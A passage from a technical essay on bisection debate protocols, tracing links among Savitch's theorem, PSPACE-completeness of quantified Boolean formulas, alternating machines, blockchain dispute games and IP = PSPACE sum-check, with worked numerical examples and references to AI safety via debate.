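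The judge's working time is also roughly proportional to S log₂ T, and most of it is spent reading. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves the same bound for computations that may consult an outside source. The source stands for human judgement, which nobody can write down as a program. Running such a computation might require thousands of human opinions, but the judge needs only a constant number of them.

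Savitch's procedure also stores about S log₂ T bits, but it repeatedly overwrites them as it goes through the branches of the game tree one after another, while Alice and Bob write down a single branch once.

The judge doesn't even need to keep the whole transcript. It can store just two endpoints, the newly named midpoint and a round counter, because it never returns to a half that Bob didn't challenge. Savitch's procedure must keep its outer calls, because after confirming the first half of an interval it has to return to check the second. In the example, the judge needs 346 bits, while Savitch's procedure would need 35,047 bits for its 101 nested records on a path of the same length.

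An endpoint may come from much earlier in the debate. If Bob picks the first half every time, the left endpoint in the last round is still the starting configuration. This matters for a judge who can follow only a few consecutive statements at a time. Irving and colleagues give the example of a 100-statement debate and a window of three statements, and point out that these judges are still powerful in theory. To fit the bisection debate into a small window, Alice can repeat both current endpoints whenever she names a midpoint. The judge then compares them with the previous round, so she cannot change one unnoticed.

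### When both debaters name midpoints

In the debate described so far, Bob never says what the true configurations are. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed a version that requires both sides to name them. It is meant for a client who gives the same computation to several servers and wants the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

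Two parties each state a final configuration. If these differ, each party states the configuration at the midpoint. The judge compares the two midpoints and moves the dispute to the second half if they match, or to the first half if they differ. This repeats on the chosen half, so the parties always agree about the left end of the interval and disagree about the right end. When one step is left, they agree on the configuration before it and disagree on the one after it, and the judge computes that step to see which is right.

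The judge can follow this rule without knowing whether any of the configurations are true. If one party is honest, the agreed left end and that party's right end are both true, because an honest party names only true configurations. The honest party's right end will therefore match the judge's computation.

In the eight-step example, Alice says that the run ends on 13 and Bob says 9. Alice says that x4 is 9 and Bob says 5, so the dispute moves to the first half. They then agree that x2 is 11 and that x3 is 10, and each agreement moves the dispute to the second half of the remaining steps. The last disagreement is about whether the step from x3 to x4 turns 10 into 9 or 5. The debate takes the same path as before because Bob picked halves by comparing Alice's midpoint with his own.

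The parties name twice as many configurations in this version, but they can avoid most of the extra writing. In *opML*, the challenger states the midpoint and the other side replies only whether it agrees. This one-bit reply contains the same information as Bob's choice of a half.

If both parties are lying, the judge's computation may match neither of them. In Nehab and Teixeira's description of the two-party protocol, the judge tests only one party's version of the last step and declares the other the winner if the test fails, even though the winner's answer may also be false. *Dave* (2024), a later protocol for disputes among many parties, uses the last step to eliminate a claim, and the surviving claim must still be tested against other claims.

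### More than one cut per round

When each exchange of messages is slow, as on a blockchain, the debaters may prefer fewer, longer rounds. Alice can cut the interval into c equal pieces by naming c − 1 configurations at once. Any list that begins with a true configuration and ends with a false one must somewhere have a true one directly before a false one. *BitVMX* (2024), a protocol for verifying computations on Bitcoin, relies on this fact for its search. Bob finds the first false configuration in Alice's list and challenges the piece that ends there. That piece has a true left end and a false right end, so the proof for two halves works for any number of pieces.

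The number of rounds falls to log T / log c, but Alice has to write more. The figures below are for 2^100 steps and leave out the final configuration.

| Pieces per round | Rounds | Configurations Alice names | Bits at 113 per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 11,300 |
| 4 | 50 | 150 | 16,950 |
| 32 | 20 | 620 | 70,060 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10,230 | 1,155,990 |

Increasing the number of pieces from 2 to 4 cuts the number of rounds in half and adds only 50 per cent to Alice's writing. Increasing it from 32 to 1,024 also cuts the number of rounds in half but makes her write more than 16 times as much. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* notes that returns diminish as the data for one round approach the capacity of a block. Bob's messages total 100 bits in every row because identifying one step among 2^100 takes 100 bits.

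The number of pieces can be as large as T, in which case Alice writes out every step and Bob points to a false one. The same paper gives an example with matrices. A solver has multiplied two matrices, and a challenger says that one entry of the result is wrong. If the matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this entry is a sum of 1,000 products. The challenger writes down the running total after each product, and the judges check that it starts at 0 and ends on a different number from the solver's. The solver must then find a mistake in the running total, and loses if there is none. The judges check one multiplication and one addition, whereas computing the whole matrix the ordinary way would take a billion multiplications.

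Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, call this method cross-examination. It is useless for a run of 2^100 steps, which nobody could write out, but it works well on the much shorter computation that the judge performs at the end of a debate. We can express that computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. When the debate is over, Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs or points out that the final result goes against her. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob chose, its two inputs and the output Alice wrote for it. For a circuit with m gates, this comes to log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

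The halving debate keeps the transcript short enough to write down, and cross-examination spares the judge from reading most of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two to show that a judge who reads only O(log n) bits can settle every problem in PSPACE. No protocol can do substantially better in general. A judge who reads q bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, has fewer than 2^q possible places to look. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, q must be at least about log₂ n.

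### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues also apply the halving to a sum, the number of primes up to some limit. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. In each round she says how many primes lie in each half of the current range, and Bob picks a half whose count is false.

| Range | Alice's total | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts | Bob picks |
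|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 in 15, 0 in 16 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four rounds Alice has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Until then the judge only had to check that the counts for the halves added up to the total. If the two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them must be false, so Bob always has a false count to pick. If Alice had given the true total and true counts for every half, Bob could not have won.

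This is still a debate about a machine's run. The machine goes through the numbers in order and keeps a running count of the primes, so its configuration is the last number it checked and the count so far. Alice's counts imply that the machine has found 4 primes after 8 numbers, 5 after 12 and 6 after 14, which are all correct, and 7 after 15, which is false. The disputed step is the one from 14 to 15, where the count should have stayed at 6.

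Bob has more freedom with a sum than with most machines, because the two halves of a sum don't depend on each other. The number of primes from 9 to 16 is 2 whatever Alice says about the numbers from 1 to 8. If she splits her total of seven into 6 and 1, both counts are false, and Bob can win by picking either half. With most machines, the second half of the run starts from the midpoint state. Alice's second half may follow correctly from a false midpoint, and then Bob must pick the first half to win.

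For all numbers of up to 100 bits, the debate takes 100 rounds of simple arithmetic and one primality test, which can be done in polynomial time. Testing every number would take 2^100 tests, and the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2^50 steps.

The same approach works for averages, since an average is a sum divided by a count. Irving and colleagues point out that even this simple statistic requires a debate that grows in length with the logarithm of the data set's size. An average over a million records would take about 20 rounds. The debaters must also be able to compute the average of every subset that comes up and describe that subset in terms the judge understands. For whole numbers, a range such as "9 to 16" is enough.

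## The midpoint game written as a quantified Boolean formula

Irving and colleagues cite a textbook theorem for PSPACE as a whole and separately describe halving a run for simulations. But the usual proof of that theorem also works by halving a run, and the formula it produces describes the bisection debate move by move.

### Quantified formulas and the evaluation game

A Boolean formula combines variables that are either true (1) or false (0), using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). In a quantified Boolean formula, every variable also has a quantifier, which is either "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀). Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 7*, gives this example:

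```
∃x ∀y ∃z  (x ∨ y) ∧ z
```

The formula means that there is a value of x such that, for either value of y, some value of z makes the part after the quantifiers true. It is true because setting x and z to 1 works for both values of y. Any formula whose variables are all quantified is either true or false.

The order of the quantifiers matters. The formula ∀x ∃y (x = y) is true because y can take the same value as x, but ∃y ∀x (x = y) is false because a single value of y would have to equal both 0 and 1.

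Two players can turn any such formula into a game. They go through the quantifiers from left to right. Alice sets each "there exists" variable and wants the formula to come out true, while Bob sets each "for all" variable and wants it to come out false. When every variable has a value, the judge works out the result, which takes little more time than reading the formula. The formula is true exactly when Alice can force a win. Bun sets the following as an exercise:

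```
∃x1 ∀y1 ∃x2 ∀y2  (x1 ∧ y1) ∨ (x2 ∧ y2)
```

Bob wins by setting both y1 and y2 to 0, whatever Alice does, so the formula is false.

If every quantifier is "there exists", Bob has no moves, and the only question is whether some assignment makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP.

A depth-first search, like the one for the path game, finds the winner. Bun shows that the search needs memory at most proportional to the number of variables times the length of the formula. Deciding whether a quantified formula is true is therefore in PSPACE.

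### The hardest problem in PSPACE

To show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, one must also show that every other problem in PSPACE can be converted into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for quantified formulas would then give a fast algorithm for everything in PSPACE. The time limit on the conversion is essential because, as Sipser explains in *PSPACE-Completeness*, a program with polynomial memory and unlimited time could solve the original problem itself and then output any formula with the right truth value. Every problem in PSPACE would then count as complete.

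Larry Stockmeyer and his adviser Albert Meyer found the conversion at MIT. In *Beyond NP*, a survey of Stockmeyer's work, Fortnow (2005) traces it to their 1972 paper on formulas that begin with "there exists" and switch quantifiers a fixed number of times. Deciding the truth of such formulas with k blocks of quantifiers is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy. Meyer and Stockmeyer hoped these problems would help prove other problems hard, though they did not claim that the problems were natural.

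In 1973 Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer removed the limit on the number of switches between "for all" and "there exists", and proved that the resulting problem is PSPACE-complete. According to Fortnow, their proof uses techniques from Savitch's 1970 theorem. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if the part after the quantifiers is just a list of conditions on three variables each. Most later proofs that a problem is PSPACE-hard start from this problem, directly or indirectly. An early example is Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan's proof for a generalised form of the board game Hex.

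### The direct formula and its size

Stephen Cook in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently, had already shown how to describe a machine's run in a formula. They wrote the run as a table with one configuration per row. The formula has variables for the contents of each cell and conditions that ensure each row follows from the one above. A machine for a problem in NP runs for polynomially many steps, so the table and the formula have polynomial size. A machine with polynomial memory may run for 2^S steps, so its table may have 2^S rows.

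Savitch's recursion suggests a more compact approach. Let F(u, v, k) be a formula for "the machine can get from u to v in at most 2^k steps". Each configuration, such as u, stands for S true/false variables. The direct translation is

```
F(u, v, k) = ∃m [ F(u, m, k-1) ∧ F(m, v, k-1) ]
```

The base case F(u, v, 0) is the step formula, which is true if u = v or the machine can go from u to v in one step.

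This formula is correct but far too long. F at level k contains two copies of F at level k−1, four at level k−2, and so on down to 2^k copies of the step formula. A run of T steps therefore needs about T copies of the step formula, or roughly 10^30 when T = 2^100.

Sipser points out that this failure was predictable, because the formula contains no "for all". It is just a satisfiability problem, and its midpoints, written out in order, are the rows of Cook and Levin's table. If a fast program could write a polynomial-length formula of this kind for every problem in PSPACE, PSPACE would equal NP.

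### One copy for both halves

Just as Savitch's algorithm reuses the same memory for both halves of a run, a formula can reuse the same text for both halves, because "A and B" means the same as "for every choice between A and B, the chosen statement is true". Sipser recalls that the people who worked on the proof at MIT called this the "abbreviation trick".

In the University of Washington lecture, a single "for all" bit b makes the choice. With the variables renamed to match the formula above, the result is

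```
F(u, v, k) = ∃m ∀b ∃s,t [  (b  → (s = u ∧ t = m))
                          ∧ (¬b → (s = m ∧ t = v))
                          ∧ F(s, t, k-1) ]
```

The arrow means "if … then", and s = u means the two configurations agree in every bit. In the evaluation game, Alice first names a midpoint m. Bob then sets b to 1 to challenge the first half or to 0 to challenge the second. Alice then sets s and t. The first two lines force her to copy the endpoints of the half Bob picked, because a single wrong bit makes the whole formula false. The game continues with F(s, t, k−1), which now appears only once.

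If L(k) is the length of the formula at level k, the direct version gives

L(k) = 2 · L(k−1) + O(S),

while the repaired version gives

L(k) = L(k−1) + O(S).

Each level of the repaired version adds 3S + 1 variables and 4S comparisons between bits. When S is 100, that is 301 variables and 400 comparisons, or about 2,000 symbols if each variable and connective counts as one. The table compares the two formulas for S = 100 and T = 2^100, leaving out any extra variables inside the step formula.

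| | Direct formula | Repaired formula |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the step formula | 2^100 | 1 |
| Variables | about 10^32 | 30,100 |
| Symbols outside the step formula | more than 10^32 | about 200,000 |

In general the repaired formula has length O(S log T), which is at most O(S²). *Lecture 9* (Bishnu, 2010) derives the same O(S²) bound, which matches the memory bound in Savitch's theorem. A program can write the formula in polynomial time without running the machine, because it needs only the input, the machine's transition table and S. If u is the starting configuration and v is the accepting configuration, the formula is true exactly when the machine accepts.

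Bun and Bishnu write the repair slightly differently, letting Bob name the two endpoints himself:

```
F(u, v, k) = ∃m ∀x,y [ ((x = u ∧ y = m) ∨ (x = m ∧ y = v))
                       → F(x, y, k-1) ]
```

Bob now writes 2S bits per round instead of one. If he writes two configurations that are not the endpoints of either half, the "if" part is false, so the whole statement is true and Alice wins. Bob therefore loses if there is a copying mistake in this version, whereas Alice loses in the Washington version. Both versions prove the theorem, but the single bit makes a debate transcript shorter.

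### How a formula describes one step

The remaining piece, the step formula, describes just two consecutive rows of Cook and Levin's table. It can be short because a machine's head changes only the cell it is on and moves by at most one cell, so a cell's next contents depend only on that cell and its two neighbours.

The earlier example, the move from (q7, 3, 10010) to (q3, 4, 10110), shows how this works. Each cell records its symbol and, if the head is there, the control state.

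| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0 | 0, q7 | 1 | 0 |
| After | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, q3 | 0 |

One condition for cell 4 is that if it holds a 1 and cell 3 holds a 0 with the head on it in state q7, then cell 4 must next hold a 1 with the head on it in state q3. Cell 1 falls under the condition that a cell stays the same if the head is neither on it nor next to it. The number of conditions per cell depends on the machine's table but not on the size of its memory, so the whole step formula has length O(S). Recording the control state in the cells instead of writing it once lengthens the configuration by only a constant factor.

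If the machine is nondeterministic, the only change is that the step formula needs a few more "there exists" variables to specify which allowed move the machine makes. Sipser notes that this gives another proof of Savitch's theorem, because a program can convert the nondeterministic machine's problem into a short formula, which a deterministic machine can then evaluate in polynomial memory.

### Four steps of the mod-16 example

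The machine from the eight-step debate replaces x with (5x + 3) mod 16. Starting from 1, it goes to 8, 11, 10 and then 5. A configuration takes four bits, and the step formula Step(x, y) needs one condition for each bit of y:

| Bit of y | Required value |
|---|---|
| ones | the opposite of x's ones bit |
| twos | 1 if x's ones and twos bits are equal, otherwise 0 |
| fours | x's fours bit, flipped if x ends in 10 |
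| eights | x's eights bit, flipped if x ends in 01 or 010 |

For example, 8 is 1000 in binary. Its ones bit is 0, so y's ones bit must be 1. Its last two bits are equal, so y's twos bit must also be 1. The other two bits stay the same, so y is 1011, which is 11 in decimal.

The claim that the machine gets from 1 to 5 in four steps takes two levels:

```
∃m1 ∀b1 ∃s1,t1,m2 ∀b2 ∃s2,t2
  [  (b1  → (s1 = 1  ∧ t1 = m1))
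   ∧ (¬b1 → (s1 = m1 ∧ t1 = 5))
   ∧ (b2  → (s2 = s1 ∧ t2 = m2))
   ∧ (¬b2 → (s2 = m2 ∧ t2 = t1))
   ∧ Step(s2, t2) ]
```

All the quantifiers are now at the front. Moving them there does not change the meaning, because the inner variables do not appear in the outer conditions. This version requires exactly four steps, because Step does not allow the machine to stay where it is.

Alice opens with m1 = 11, the true midpoint. Bob then makes two binary choices, so the game can go four ways.

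| b1 | s1 and t1 | m2 | b2 | Step the judge checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 11 | 8 | 1 | from 1 to 8 |
| 1 | 1 and 11 | 8 | 0 | from 8 to 11 |
| 0 | 11 and 5 | 10 | 1 | from 11 to 10 |
| 0 | 11 and 5 | 10 | 0 | from 10 to 5 |

All four steps are correct, so Alice wins every time and the formula is true. The rows also contain the machine's entire run, with one step in each row. Bishnu compares a winning strategy in such a game to the short proof available for every "yes" answer to an NP problem, except that the strategy is not short. For a run of 2^100 steps, the table would have 2^100 rows, of which a debate plays out only one.

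If we replace the 5 in the formula with 9, the number Alice falsely claimed for x4 in the eight-step debate, the players repeat the last two rounds of that debate. Alice names 11 and then 10, and Bob sets both b1 and b2 to 0. The judge then evaluates Step(10, 9). In binary, 10 is 1010. It ends in 010, so both the fours bit and the eights bit must flip, and the result should be 0101, or 5. But 9 is 1001, which has the wrong fours and eights bits, so the formula comes out false and Bob wins.

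Alice might try to avoid losing by copying an endpoint incorrectly. After Bob's first choice, she could set s1 to 15 instead of 11. The machine does go from 15 to 14 and then to 9, so Step would be true whatever Bob chose next. But she would still lose, because the second line of the formula requires s1 to equal m1, which is 11.

For a run this short, the direct formula is smaller. It has four copies of Step and 12 variables for its three midpoints, while the repaired formula has one copy and 26 variables. The repair is worthwhile for long runs, because the direct formula grows in proportion to T and the repaired one in proportion to log T.

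### The bisection debate inside the proof

Alice has no freedom in setting s and t, so they add nothing to the strategy of the game. Without them, the players' moves are

```
∃m1 ∀b1 ∃m2 ∀b2 ∃m3 ∀b3 …
```

Each "there exists" block encodes a midpoint, and each "for all" bit selects a half. For S = 100 and T = 2^100, Alice writes 100 midpoints of 100 bits each and Bob writes 100 single bits, as in the bisection debate. The variables s and t correspond to the endpoints that Alice repeats for a judge who can follow only a few statements at a time.

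The Washington lecture describes the formula's variables as the players' moves. In each round, one player picks a configuration and the other picks a bit that selects which half to challenge. Bun first defines the path game and then translates it into a quantified Boolean formula.

Irving and colleagues prove their theorem about PSPACE by citing the textbook, so they are already relying on the bisection game. If we convert a machine's run into a formula in the standard way and let the debaters set the variables, they play the game that the paper describes separately for simulations. The two games match because of this conversion. Some problems in PSPACE have a more natural formula of their own, which leads to a different debate.

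*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) presents the same game using alternating machines instead of formulas. The game takes O(S) rounds of O(S) steps each, so an alternating machine finishes it in time O(S²).

Fortnow explained these machines in 2005 as a game with a fixed polynomial-time judge, thirteen years before Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate.

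## Naming midpoints and assigning variables compared

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a deterministic machine that has 100-bit configurations and runs for 2^100 steps. They can debate the run directly by naming midpoints and picking halves. Alternatively, the judge can convert the machine into a quantified formula by the standard method, and the debaters can argue by setting its variables. The table compares the two debates, leaving out the final configuration that Alice states at the start.

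| | Direct debate | Debate about the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A move | a configuration (Alice) or a half (Bob) | a truth value for a variable |
| Rounds | 100 | 100, or 30,100 moves if each move sets one variable |
| Bits per round | Alice 100, Bob 1 | Alice 300, Bob 1 |
| The judge's final task | apply the machine's rule once | evaluate about 200,000 symbols and the step formula |
| Translation to check | none | the formula must match the machine |
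| Can a reader follow a move? | yes, if the memory's contents mean something to them | only after translating it back |
| What an honest player must know | the true configuration at each midpoint | which values make the rest of the formula true or false |

In the earlier four-step example, Alice names the midpoint 11 by setting four variables to 1, 0, 1 and 1. If each variable counts as a separate move, one move commits her to a single bit of the machine's memory. Of the 300 bits she writes per round, 200 copy the endpoints of the half that Bob picked, so only 10,100 of the 30,100 variables involve a choice.

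Some versions of the formula game make the players take turns setting one variable each. The formula then needs dummy variables for Bob between Alice's variables, and the debate grows to about 60,000 moves, almost half of which do nothing. Barrington and Maciel (2000) point out in *Lecture 11* that strict turns are unnecessary as long as it is clear who moves next.

Most of the 200,000 symbols are there to check Alice's copying. The direct debate avoids this work because the judge keeps track of the endpoints. The formula's judge could avoid most of it too, with a rule that Barrington and Maciel describe for games in general. A player who breaks the rules forfeits, and so does a player who wrongly accuses the other of breaking them. Any challenge ends the game, so the judge settles at most one. Bob would point to one bit that Alice had copied incorrectly, and the judge would compare it with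 the original.

The translation can introduce errors that the debate won't reveal. The step formula for the mod-16 machine has one condition for each of four bits. Suppose the program that writes the formula leaves out the condition for the eights bit. The machine goes from 10 to 5 (0101 in binary), but the faulty formula also allows a step from 10 to 13 (1101). Alice can then claim that the machine starts at 1 and reaches 13 after four steps. She names only true midpoints and wins whatever Bob does. The judge evaluates the formula correctly and still reaches the wrong verdict. To prevent this, the judge has to write or check the formula, whereas in the direct debate the judge needs only the machine's rule.

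A midpoint such as "after 14 numbers, the count of primes is 6" makes sense by itself, whereas "variable 2,318 is true" does not. But configurations can also be hard to read, such as a snapshot of a compiled program's memory, which is a long string of bits to anyone who doesn't know what the bits stand for.

A player who knows how the formula was built can use the same knowledge in both debates, since the right values for a midpoint's variables are the bits of the true configuration. A player who sees only the formula must work out before each move whether the remaining formula would be true, which is the PSPACE-complete problem itself.

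### Simulations and games

Halving suits problems that already consist of a sequence of steps, such as simulations and long calculations. Irving and colleagues extend the idea to arguments that seem long because each step depends on the one before. A debater can state what the first half of the argument concludes, and the debate can then continue on whichever half is in doubt.

Other problems consist of moves and replies. To settle whether the first player can win from a given position in Go, Alice and Bob can play on from there while the judge checks the rules and counts the score. Irving and colleagues call this case "particularly natural". The question already has the form of a quantified formula: there is a move for Black such that, for every reply by White, there is another move for Black, and so on up to the turn limit.

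To debate the same question by halving, somebody must first turn it into a computation. A machine would search the tree of possible games, keeping in memory one line of play and notes on what it had found so far. If a game lasts 200 moves and each move is one of 361 points or a pass, there are up to 362^200 lines of play, or about 2^1,700. Halving a search through all of them takes at least 1,700 rounds. In each round Alice has to write out the machine's notes and a line of play, which takes 1,800 bits at 9 bits per move. She writes more than 3 million bits in total, compared with 1,800 for playing the game. Her claims would also be about the search, such as which line the machine is examining after 2^1,699 steps, and a Go player could not assess such a claim by looking at the board.

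A problem can have this structure without being a game. Barrington and Maciel give the example of deciding whether a circuit is the smallest one that computes its function. Bob names a smaller circuit that he says computes the same function, and Alice names an input on which the two circuits differ. The judge runs both circuits on that input, so the debate ends after two moves. A machine would have to compare the original with every smaller circuit, possibly on every input.

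### Why debates stay within PSPACE

Neither kind of debate can settle a problem outside PSPACE. Consider any debate with at most p messages of q bits each, where p and q are polynomials in the input length and the judge runs in polynomial time. The following procedure finds the winner under optimal play:

```
Winner(transcript):
    if the transcript is complete:
        return the player the judge chooses
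    for every possible next message y:
        if Winner(transcript + y) is the player whose turn it is:
            return that player
    return the other player
```

As with the path game, working backwards shows that the procedure is correct. For a complete transcript, it returns the judge's verdict. At any earlier point, the player to move can force a win exactly when some message leads to a position that this player wins, and the procedure searches for such a message.

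Like Savitch's algorithm, the procedure keeps only one line of play in memory at a time, in this case a transcript of at most pq bits. It also needs memory for the judge's computation, which runs in polynomial time and so can use only polynomially many memory cells. The procedure can reuse these cells for every verdict, so the total memory is polynomial, although it may have to run the judge 2^(pq) times. For the direct debate in the table, the transcript takes about 10,100 bits, and the procedure may need up to 2^10,100 verdicts.

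The proof depends on how much memory the judge uses, not how long it runs. Even with an exponential-time judge, debates could not decide problems outside PSPACE if the judge's memory remained polynomial.

In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate may be arbitrarily long, but the judge reads only O(log n) bits of it and of the input. The extra length does not help. If the judge never looks at a round, an honest debater can skip it by imagining a reply from the opponent and continuing from there. A judge who reads a·log₂ n bits, for some constant a, can look in fewer than n^a places, so at most n^a rounds matter. These debates therefore stay within PSPACE too, except that the judge may need a polynomial amount of fixed advice for each input length.

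Judges who toss coins can read even less of the debate. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* recounts a theorem of Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor that a constant number of bits is enough for every problem in PSPACE, if the judge accepts some chance of error. Drucker shortened these debates to roughly the size of the original judge's circuit. In his version, the debaters encode their messages so that, if Bob should win, he can make the transcript differ in many places from every transcript that would let Alice win, and a few random checks are likely to find a problem. The constant number of bits excludes the input, which the judge may read in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count input bits too, and show that a judge with coins then needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits if the answer depends on the whole input.

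### Alternating machines

The alternating machines of Chandra and colleagues are nondeterministic machines that model these games with two kinds of control state. In an existential state, Alice chooses the next step, and the machine accepts if at least one allowed step leads to acceptance. In a universal state, Bob chooses, and the machine accepts only if all allowed steps do.

They also describe the machine as a parallel computer. Whenever it has several options, it starts a process for each one and waits for them to report whether they accept. It then combines their reports with "or" in an existential state and with "and" in a universal one.

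Two of their theorems show that alternating polynomial time equals PSPACE:

- An alternating machine can do in time proportional to S² whatever a nondeterministic machine can do with memory S, by playing the midpoint game.
- A deterministic machine can do with memory proportional to T whatever an alternating machine can do in time T, by searching the game tree depth first.

Together, the theorems also give Savitch's theorem. Nondeterministic memory S becomes alternating time S², which becomes deterministic memory S².

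Chandra and colleagues found the same relationship at other levels, where EXPTIME and EXPSPACE are the problems solvable with exponential time and exponential memory.

| What limits the alternating machine | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| logarithmic memory | P |
| polynomial time | PSPACE |
| polynomial memory | EXPTIME |
| exponential time | EXPSPACE |

Barrington and Maciel use a game on a circuit to prove that a judge with logarithmic memory is enough for P. The players start at the output. At each "or" gate Alice chooses one of the gate's inputs to follow, and at each "and" gate Bob does. Alice wins if they end on an input bit whose value is 1. The judge only has to remember which gate they have reached.

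The row for polynomial memory shows why a debate needs a limit on its number of moves. Without one, a game with small positions can express any problem in EXPTIME, and Chandra and colleagues mention two-person games for which finding the winner takes exponential time. This is why Irving and colleagues specified a turn limit when they listed Go among the problems in PSPACE.

### One halving argument behind both proofs

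Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including Irving, sketch a "Savitch-like" proof that debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, in which Alice and Bob split the computation in half directly. The 2018 proof, which uses quantified formulas, relies on the same idea, because the completeness theorem for those formulas is also proved by splitting a computation in half.

The direct proof does not need the completeness theorem, and Barrington and Maciel in fact derive that theorem from the direct debate. They first show that any debate with a polynomial-time judge can be written as a quantified formula. Each bit that Alice or Bob writes becomes a variable, and a final block of "there exists" variables describes the judge's computation. They then use midpoints to prove that every problem in PSPACE has such a debate. Together, these results show that every problem in PSPACE can be converted into a quantified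 formula.

The bounds for the two methods also match. For a problem solvable with memory S, Drucker gives a debate whose judge is a circuit with about S² gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. He credits this bound to both Stockmeyer and Meyer's 1973 paper on formulas and the 1981 paper on alternating machines.

For games like Go, the formula route doesn't require bisecting a computation, because the formula comes from the rules of the game. For PSPACE as a whole, the completeness theorem provides a common format, so one judge who can evaluate formulas can settle any problem that somebody has translated into a formula.

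### One prover and a judge who tosses coins

The common format also lets coin tosses replace Bob. When a judge picks halves at random, the chance of finding a single false step in a run of T steps is 1/T. In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) proved that coins can work much better if the prover makes claims about polynomials. IP is the class of problems for which a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge who tosses coins. The judge always accepts a true claim from an honest prover and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, which repetition can make as small as desired. Drucker describes such a proof as a debate in which one player writes only random strings.

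Shamir built on the sum-check method of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. Barrington and Maciel (2000, *Lecture 14*) recall a "frenzy of electronic communication" as researchers raced to complete the proof. The other half of the equality, that IP is contained in PSPACE, follows from a depth-first search like the one above, except that at each coin toss the search averages over the outcomes instead of looking for the best move.

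The false formula ∃y ∀x (x = y) shows how the method works. The polynomial E(x, y) = 1 − x − y + 2xy is 1 when x and y are the same bit and 0 when they are different. Following *Lecture Notes 22*, we replace "for all" with a product over the values 0 and 1, and "there exists" with a sum:

E(0,0) · E(1,0) + E(0,1) · E(1,1) = 1 · 0 + 0 · 1 = 0

A true formula would give a nonzero number. Suppose all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101, and Alice claims that the total is 1.

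1. The judge asks for E(0, y) · E(1, y) as a polynomial in y. The correct answer is y − y², but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 0. Alice needs a total of 1, so she sends the polynomial y instead.
2. The judge picks y = 7 at random. Alice is now committed to the claim that E(0, 7) · E(1, 7) = 7. The true value is 7 − 49 = −42, which leaves a remainder of 59.
3. The judge asks for E(x, 7) as a polynomial in x. The correct answer is 13x − 6. Alice sends 6x + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 7, whose product is 7.
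4. The judge picks x = 20 at random. Alice's polynomial gives 121, which leaves 20. The judge computes E(20, 7) = 254, which leaves 52, and rejects her claim.

Alice would have escaped in the first round only if the judge had picked y = 0, where her polynomial agrees with the correct one, and in the second only if the judge had picked x = 1. Her chance was therefore 1 in 101 in each round. If the judge had chosen only from 0 and 1, it would have been 1 in 2.

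Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d values. But each "for all" multiplies two polynomials and can double the degree, so a long formula would soon produce polynomials too long to write down. Liu (2026), in *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems*, describes Shen's remedy, which adds rounds that replace powers such as y² with y. This makes no difference when y is 0 or 1. Every polynomial Alice sends then has degree at most 2, so her chance of escaping in each round is at most 2/q when the judge picks from q numbers. With a million rounds and q of about 2^61, her total chance is less than one in a trillion.

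Midpoints can also be turned into polynomials. Let M be a table with a row and a column for every configuration, containing a 1 where the machine goes from the row's configuration to the column's in one step and a 0 elsewhere. The entry of M² for u and v is Σ M(u, m) · M(m, v), summed over all midpoints m. For a deterministic machine, this entry is 1 if the machine gets from u to v in two steps and 0 otherwise. Squaring log₂ T times covers the whole run. Joshua Cook (2022), in *More Verifier Efficient Interactive Protocols for Bounded Space*, extends the table to a polynomial and has the judge undo the squarings one at a time. Sum-check replaces the sum over midpoints with a random m, which usually isn't a configuration because its coordinates need not be 0 or 1. The judge then draws a line through the points (u, m) and (m, v) and continues from a random point on it, which reduces two claims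 to one. Cook gets IP = PSPACE "with fewer steps" than the proof through formulas. The judge's running time is about n + S log T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doing without Bob adds little to the judge's work. Barrington and Maciel had taught a similar proof in 2000, which they credit to Steven Rudich. For a nondeterministic machine, the entries count paths, and a count that is a multiple of the chosen prime would be treated as zero. Cook and Rothblum (2023), in *Efficient Interactive Proofs for Non-Deterministic Bounded Space*, avoid this by replacing the sum with a randomised version of "or".

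Liu built on the sum-check method for formulas to show that two messages are enough for every problem in PSPACE if the judge and the prover can exchange quantum states. The judge sends one quantum bit from each of a set of entangled pairs, and the prover sends back a single quantum state. The judge then tests whether all the sum-check rounds are consistent with one another, instead of playing them in order. If every such proof could be reduced to a constant number of messages without quantum states, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

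## Debaters with limited computing power and computations with random steps

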